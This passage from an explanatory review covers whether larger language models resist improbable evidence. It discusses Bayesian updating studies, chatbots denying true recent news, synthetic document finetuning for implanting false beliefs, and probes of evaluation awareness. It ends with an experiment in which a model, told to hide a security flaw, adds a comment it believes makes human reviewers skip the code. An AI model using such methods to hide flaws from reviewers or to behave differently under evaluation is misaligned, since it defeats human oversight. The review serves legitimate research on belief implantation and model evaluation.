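Two made-up examples show how the prior and the evidence interact. In the first, a weak and a strong predictor read the same report of an unlikely event. The weak one starts with odds of 1:20 for the event and multiplies them by 50 after reading the report. The strong one starts at 1:200 and notices a mistake in the report, such as a minister with the wrong title, so it multiplies its odds by only 10.

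| Predictor and report | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Final odds | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, flawed report | 1:20 | 50 | 2.5:1 | 71% |
| Strong, flawed report | 1:200 | 10 | 1:20 | 5% |
| Strong, flawless report | 1:200 | 10,000 | 50:1 | 98% |

The lower prior alone would have reduced the probability from 71% to 20%, and noticing the mistake reduces it to 5%. With a flawless report, the strong predictor is more confident than the weak one. If the weak predictor can't tell the two reports apart, its probability is 71% for both.

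In the second example, a strong learner and a weak learner each see 32 reversed labels. The strong learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the reversed rule, but each label multiplies the odds in the rule's favour by 1.5. After 32 labels, those odds have grown by a factor of about 430,000, so the strong learner favours the rule by about 430 to 1 and changes its answer, even though it gave the rule a lower prior than the weak learner did. The weak learner starts at 20 to 1 against the rule, but each label multiplies the odds in the rule's favour by only 1.05. The total factor is about 4.8, which leaves the rule's probability at about 19%, so the weak learner keeps its original answer.

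This is one way larger models could follow reversed examples more readily and still resist a single false statement. The prior matters most when there is only one piece of weak evidence, but the rate of learning can matter more when there are many consistent examples.

The second example is generous, because it treats every label as independent evidence. *Belief Dynamics* instead assumes that evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes the same assumption and gives the number of examples at which a model tips towards a new hypothesis as

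N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

where b plays the part of the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is between 0 and 1 and measures how quickly the returns diminish. With no diminishing returns (α = 0), the strong learner tips after about 17 examples and the weak one after about 61. With α = 0.5, these become about 290 and 3,770, so neither learner would adopt the reversed rule after 32. The paper also proposes that more complex hypotheses start with a lower b, which would make an elaborate invented world harder to establish than a simple one.

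### What "sharper" can mean

A better predictor doesn't always have a sharper prior, though arguments often assume it does. A lower average error doesn't require a lower probability for every unlikely event. Suppose a surprising event happens 1% of the time. A weak model trained on very few such events assigns it a probability of 0.01%, which is a sharper but overconfident prior, and a better model assigns it 1%. Using −log p, the average loss is about 0.092 for the weak model and 0.056 for the better one. The better model gives the event 100 times the probability, so it would need less evidence to accept a report of it.

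A prior can be sharp about the next outcome or about the process that produces it. Imagine two predictors that both give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. One treats every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and the other starts as if it had already seen 49 heads and 49 tails. If the next 10 flips include 8 heads, the first predictor moves to 75% and the second to about 53%. Their first predictions were identical, so they couldn't show which predictor would be harder to move.

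The same applies to text. A model can be almost certain that "the capital of Germany is" continues with "Berlin" and still switch quickly to another city once the prompt shows that the text comes from a novel. How readily it switches depends on how much probability it gives to novels of that kind, which its prediction for the sentence alone doesn't reveal.

### Do larger models move less?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers", and the model must predict whether the speaker's favourite author is Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The researchers measured the odds between the two authors before and after the evidence, and the probability of the evidence given each author. They compared the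 change in log odds with the change Bayes' rule required.

The correlation between the required and actual changes rose with model size in nearly every comparison. This measure of consistency had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The table shows the slope of the actual changes against the required ones, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

| Family | Parameters, smaller and larger | Slope, smaller model | Slope, larger model |
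|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1.2 billion, 8 billion | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 billion, 14.8 billion | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 billion, 10.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Pythia | 0.2 billion, 12 billion | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion, 1.6 billion | 0.35 | 0.33 |

All the models moved too little in response to evidence, but the larger ones usually moved more. Evidence that should multiply the odds by 100 would multiply them by about 6 in the smaller Qwen model and about 9 in the larger one. Even the best model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. These results are still direct evidence against the idea that larger models are harder to move, although choosing between two authors is a much easier case than accepting a report of a nuclear war.

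Coin flips allow a more exact test, because the right answer is known. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested started with a bias towards heads. When the prompt said how often the coin landed on heads, base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated rate. Across Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference to this bias, so larger models didn't have sharper priors here.

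Showing the models actual sequences of flips moved them much more than a statement about the coin did. Even three flips helped noticeably, although 100 didn't remove the error completely. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia was often further from the right answer than smaller models were. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors to bad priors rather than faulty updating, but they also found that models gave older flips less weight. If each new flip reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, for example, the whole sequence could never count for more than 10 flips. A long run of examples might then provide less evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

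*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to instruction-tuned models with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' predictions often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The larger models therefore moved too easily, but the wording of the prompt may have contributed. It asked the models to "Predict the next flip", and if a coin lands on tails 75% of the time, the best single guess is always tails. A model that puts nearly all its probability on tails may be giving its best guess rather than estimating the coin's bias.

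Another of their tests separates the two terms in the sum over sources. A model was given one user's ratings of a series of films with anonymised titles, and had to infer which of four types the user belonged to and predict their rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type of user, but this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. A model may therefore identify the kind of source behind a text without fully using that information to predict what comes next.

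### Measuring the prior and the rate of learning separately

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that could separate the two effects. It predicts the probability that a model gives to the next example after seeing n examples of a task:

p(n) = [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn+1) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ⁺(P⁺)^(Kn) + ρ⁻(P⁻)^(Kn)]

Here ρ⁺ is the prior probability of the task and ρ⁻ is that of the alternatives. P⁺ is the probability of an example if the task is the right one, P⁻ is its probability otherwise, and K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The odds for the task after n examples are

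(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) × (P⁺ / P⁻)^(Kn)

so each example multiplies the odds by (P⁺ / P⁻)^K. For the strong learner in the second made-up example, ρ⁺ / ρ⁻ is 1:1,000 and this factor is 1.5.

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models that they trained on artificial text from five sources in equal amounts. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected from the equal mix. Longer examples produced faster learning, especially in the larger models. They then trained the models further on just one of the sources. The prior eventually shifted abruptly towards that source, but only after more training in the larger models. This somewhat supports the idea that larger models have priors that are harder to move, but it concerns changes to a model's parameters, not its response to a prompt, and the models had at most 114 million parameters.

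They also fitted the formula to seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but the comparison they interpret in detail is between two models of the same size, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruction tuning lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt could still bring the behaviour back.

To learn whether priors and rates of learning change separately with size, researchers would need to compare the fitted values across large models of the same family. But if a model already gives the next example a fairly high probability at the start, it could have a high prior for the task, or the example could also be probable under the alternatives. The data may not distinguish these explanations, and the estimate of K will depend on which one the fit corresponds to. Tasks with a very low prior are better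 because researchers can observe the model both before and after it changes its answer.

Researchers can also try to change the prior directly. *Belief Dynamics* did this with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, steering shifted how many examples the model needed before it adopted a persona, as a change in the prior would. On five sets of persona questions, the Bayesian formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results it hadn't been fitted to. The formula is therefore useful for predicting behaviour, but the main tests were on one model, so they don't show whether model size affects the prior.

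### Are language models Bayesian at all?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that it is not. Their test uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as the results of patients in a drug trial. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients and predicts the result for another. If it first invents results for more patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the invented results contain no new information. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and a Bayesian predictor of such data must have it.

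Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when generating 25 more, but failures were more common when generating 100. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, which did worse than the largest GPT-3, possibly because of instruction tuning. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. For two of the models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly than it should have as they saw more data.

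These tests show that the models aren't exact Bayesians, but the tests used small artificial problems. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) objects that such tests often rely on samples of a model's output, which makes it hard to separate the model's actual probabilities from the effects of sampling.

Good predictions from a Bayesian formula don't settle the question either. Arora and colleagues found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted real models about equally well, and they don't claim to prove that language models are Bayesian. A formula whose prior and evidence can both be adjusted can also explain almost any single answer after the fact. Tests like the one by Imran and colleagues are more demanding because they measure the prior and the evidence separately before checking the result.

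A model's behaviour can also become less Bayesian during a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the beliefs that models stated during games with estimates read from their internal activations. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated beliefs did, but they followed it less closely as the games went on.

These objections also weaken the argument that a sharp prior is hard to move, because that argument assumes models update by Bayes' rule. For example, if a model gives recent text too much weight, a premise near the end of the prompt could change its prediction even when the prior should have outweighed it.

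## Do larger models believe improbable reports and invented documents?

Capable chat models have denied true news, and even the current date, because both came after their training data ended. These incidents don't show whether larger models make this mistake more often. When researchers train models on invented documents, larger models accept the documents' claims at least as readily as smaller models do.

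### True news that models denied

In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly afterwards, Wired asked the free versions of several chatbots why the United States had done this. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes ChatGPT as replying, "That didn't happen". Perplexity, an AI search service, also disputed the event.

The question's premise was true, but it would have been false a week earlier. ChatGPT's reply would have been correct then, and a test like FreshQA would have credited it with rejecting a false premise.

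Google's Gemini 3 made a similar mistake when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release in November 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. It rejected the claim that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery, then apologised once it could look up the date. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described trying to convince models of facts such as who their political leaders were.

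Models sometimes explain such a date away in their reasoning. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes using Gemini 3 Pro to edit a newsletter about recent AI events. A summary of the model's reasoning called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a Google forum post, Gemini 2.5 attributed some 2025 dates to a faulty clock in the user's computer. When the user questioned this, it apologised, then said that April 2025 was about a year away.

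The Bayesian account predicts explanations such as fiction or a faulty clock when a model gives the reported date a very low probability. But Gemini 3 was wrong to give the date such a low probability. Google released it more than ten months after the end of 2024, so no member of the public could have used it in 2024. A better predictor would have expected a later date, because developers always release a model some time after its training data ends.

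A model that rejects implausible premises will also wrongly deny some true ones. Without search, it has little basis for telling a true report of a surprising new event from an invented one. Its sensitivity is close to zero, so a threshold that rejects more invented reports also rejects more true ones. The tuned models that wrongly flagged sound questions in FalseQA, by contrast, had learned something about the topics. Searching the web helps because it gives the model new evidence about the event itself.

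A model that relies on its expectations can do worse than guessing, because events that make the news are often surprising. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, wrote true and false versions of several events that happened after their models' training data ended. In one true version, a plane crashed at Muan airport in South Korea, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. In the false version, it landed safely. Before further training, models in some cases chose the false versions at a high rate, probably because these seemed more likely.

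When Wang and colleagues asked open-ended questions about recent events, the original models declined to answer about half the time, on the grounds that the event came after their training data. Declining leaves the user without an answer, but it is better than telling them that a real event never happened.

It isn't clear how much of the denial comes from pre-training and how much from later training. A base model may give a 2025 date a low probability, but pre-training doesn't specifically teach it to dispute the date with a user. Post-training teaches a model to answer as an assistant and to object to mistakes. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guesses that Gemini's disbelief is a side effect of training it to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Nobody in that discussion tested the idea.

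*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* suggests that the role a model plays can matter too. The researcher trained Qwen3-32B on facts set in 2025 and on the claim that Qwen's training data ended in 2024. The model then refused to answer because of its cutoff date more often when the prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude. The effect was small, but the model had learned the same facts in both cases, so the difference came from how the prompt described it.

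### Training a model on invented documents

A prompt can only give a model evidence, but training can change the prior itself. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied a method called synthetic document finetuning, which makes a model act as if an invented claim were true. It has four steps:

1. The researchers start from a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
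2. A language model summarises the key facts and lists kinds of document that might mention them, such as news articles and textbooks.
3. It writes about 40,000 documents, then revises them to make them more realistic and consistent.
4. The researchers train the target model on the documents as if they were more pre-training text.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in many different contexts. They leave open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense. Their tests include multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In the hardest test, the model reads descriptions of the true world and the invented one and reasons about which is more likely.

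Scores on that test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. For example, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, although it follows an inverse square law. The model used the cube law to solve a physics problem but chose the true description when it saw both.

To test how firmly models hold these beliefs, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and checked whether the model used each claim in related tasks. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test this claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

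They also challenged the implanted beliefs. In one test, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. The model kept most of the beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them, but it was more likely to give up claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

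A third kind of test used internal activations. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a classifier to tell true statements from false ones. Each time, they tested the classifier on a topic left out of its training. The table shows how many of the false claims the classifier missed.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
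| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

The classifier's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifier may have picked up on traces of those words. But in the behavioural tests, the least plausible claims were also the hardest to implant.

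Before training the model, Slocum and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to measure how probable it found each false answer. This prior probability explained close to 60% of the variation in most of their later measures of belief. A low prior seems to make a claim harder to implant, but this result compares different claims in one model, not models of different sizes.

More documents can partly make up for a low prior. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, while belief in the least plausible ones kept rising up to 40,000, the most the researchers tried.

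### Why training differs from prompting

For comparison, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 system prompts for each false claim, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the best one. The prompted model applied the false claims in related tasks, much as the trained model did, but often abandoned them when challenged. A prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model can still use everything it has learned about baking at 350°F when somebody questions the claim.

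Models also take less account of a text's source in training than in a prompt. A model that reads a suspicious document in its prompt can infer that the document is fake and predict accordingly. Each training step instead makes the document's words more probable, and improbable text has the most influence, as in the example of Emmy's violin.

Slocum and colleagues found strong evidence that a document's source has little effect on whether models believe it. They added a notice to every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Replacing credible people and institutions in the documents with unknown ones made no difference.

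In the one clear exception, the researchers trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they then removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the claim. They suspect that the training changed how the model role-plays but not how it ordinarily answers.

Longer reasoning didn't undo the implanted beliefs. Qwen3-32B was told to think critically and look for contradictions, but its belief in six false claims hardly changed even when it wrote up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs.

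Training can also change how a model treats claims in its prompt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each document's claim in a marked space before it. They then put new claims in that space, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user might then ask for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital.

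A reply counted as belief only if it acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. By this measure, belief in new claims rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. Part of the rise comes from the strict definition. In a smaller test, the original model acted on 30% of the claims, but only 8% of the time without citing the prompt.

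These beliefs were weaker than those from training on a single claim, and the model gave them up more often when a user pushed back. Claims about events after the training data ended also did worse than other kinds of claims on several tests. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that a model that knows nothing about an event can tell that the information must have come from the prompt. So claims that contradict nothing the model knows are not always the easiest to get it to adopt.

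### Do larger models resist invented documents more?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the same documents convince larger models less, as they should if larger models have priors that are harder to move. They used the hardest claims, those that contradict basic knowledge. Belief in these claims stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models differ in more than size, so the researchers repeated the test on models that shared an architecture and training text. Belief scores stayed flat or rose with model size on the two tests that set the true claim against the false one.

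Slocum and colleagues got a similar result with six claims and models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, in the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. In open-ended answers, belief in the claims was near its maximum and barely changed with model size. On two harder tests, larger models believed the false claims more strongly. The method worked very well on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, especially the largest, although the researchers had to train them on invented conversations instead of documents.

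The trend doesn't prove that larger models have weaker priors. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of training. A larger model could start with a lower probability for the false claim and still end up more convinced, because it learns more from each document. The prior and the rate of learning are hard to separate for the same reason when a model sees examples in a prompt.

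The researchers also developed their method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may partly explain why it showed the strongest belief of the openly available models. Their comparison of sizes used instruction-tuned models, so it can't show how base models would respond. The best evidence about the effect of size comes from the set of models that differ only in scale.

Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable models could be harder to convince through the prompt, because they have stronger priors and may be better at noticing conflicts with what they have learned. Their experiments used models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters, and they left the effect of size to future research.

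### Recognising artificial settings

A model might also discount a premise because it recognises that the whole situation is artificial. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness", and several have looked for it in models' internal activations.

The main comparison of model sizes is by Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* covers 15 instruction-tuned models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations for prompts that signalled a test and for prompts that resembled ordinary use, then took the difference between the two averages. They measured how well this difference separated 400 other prompts of the two kinds. On their scale, as on Wagner's, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

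The signal was stronger in larger models, and the researchers describe the trend as a power law, but several limitations make that conclusion less certain. They excluded the Qwen models because their results were anomalous and did not increase with size. They consider these results consistent with earlier reports that Qwen's training data had included test questions. Gemma 3 27B was also an outlier. The study included only two sizes of Llama and one of GPT-OSS, so neither family can establish a curve on its own. Changing the conversation format also substantially changed GPT-OSS 20B's score.

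The scoring method could also favour larger models. For each model, the researchers reported the score from its best layer, and larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances of a high score by luck. The researchers also measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a score of 0.3 counted as much as 0.7, even though 0.3 means the measure ranked the two kinds of prompt the wrong way round.

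Small models can also contain information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters, including small and large versions of Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. In every model, a classifier trained on its activations separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7 at the best layer.

These scores show that a model contains information about the setting, but that information may not affect its replies or appear in them. Since Chaudhary and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, their results can't show whether the ability comes from pre-training or from later stages. Some of the apparent ability may just reflect the wording of the prompts. One of the prompts that signalled a test included a direct question about whether the model was aware of being evaluated.

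A model may accept what a text says even if it can recognise the text as artificial. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B how machine-written their documents looked, it rated most of them as highly synthetic, but training on the same documents still changed its beliefs. Describing the method to models in detail, either in earlier training or in the prompt, made no difference.

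A model can also act on a claim that it can identify as false. Wang and colleagues trained one on the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a certain kind of comment. When told to hide a security flaw in the code it wrote, the model sometimes added the comment, although it nearly always recognised the claim as false when it saw the true and false descriptions together. Stating the claim in the prompt, without the training, had the same effect.
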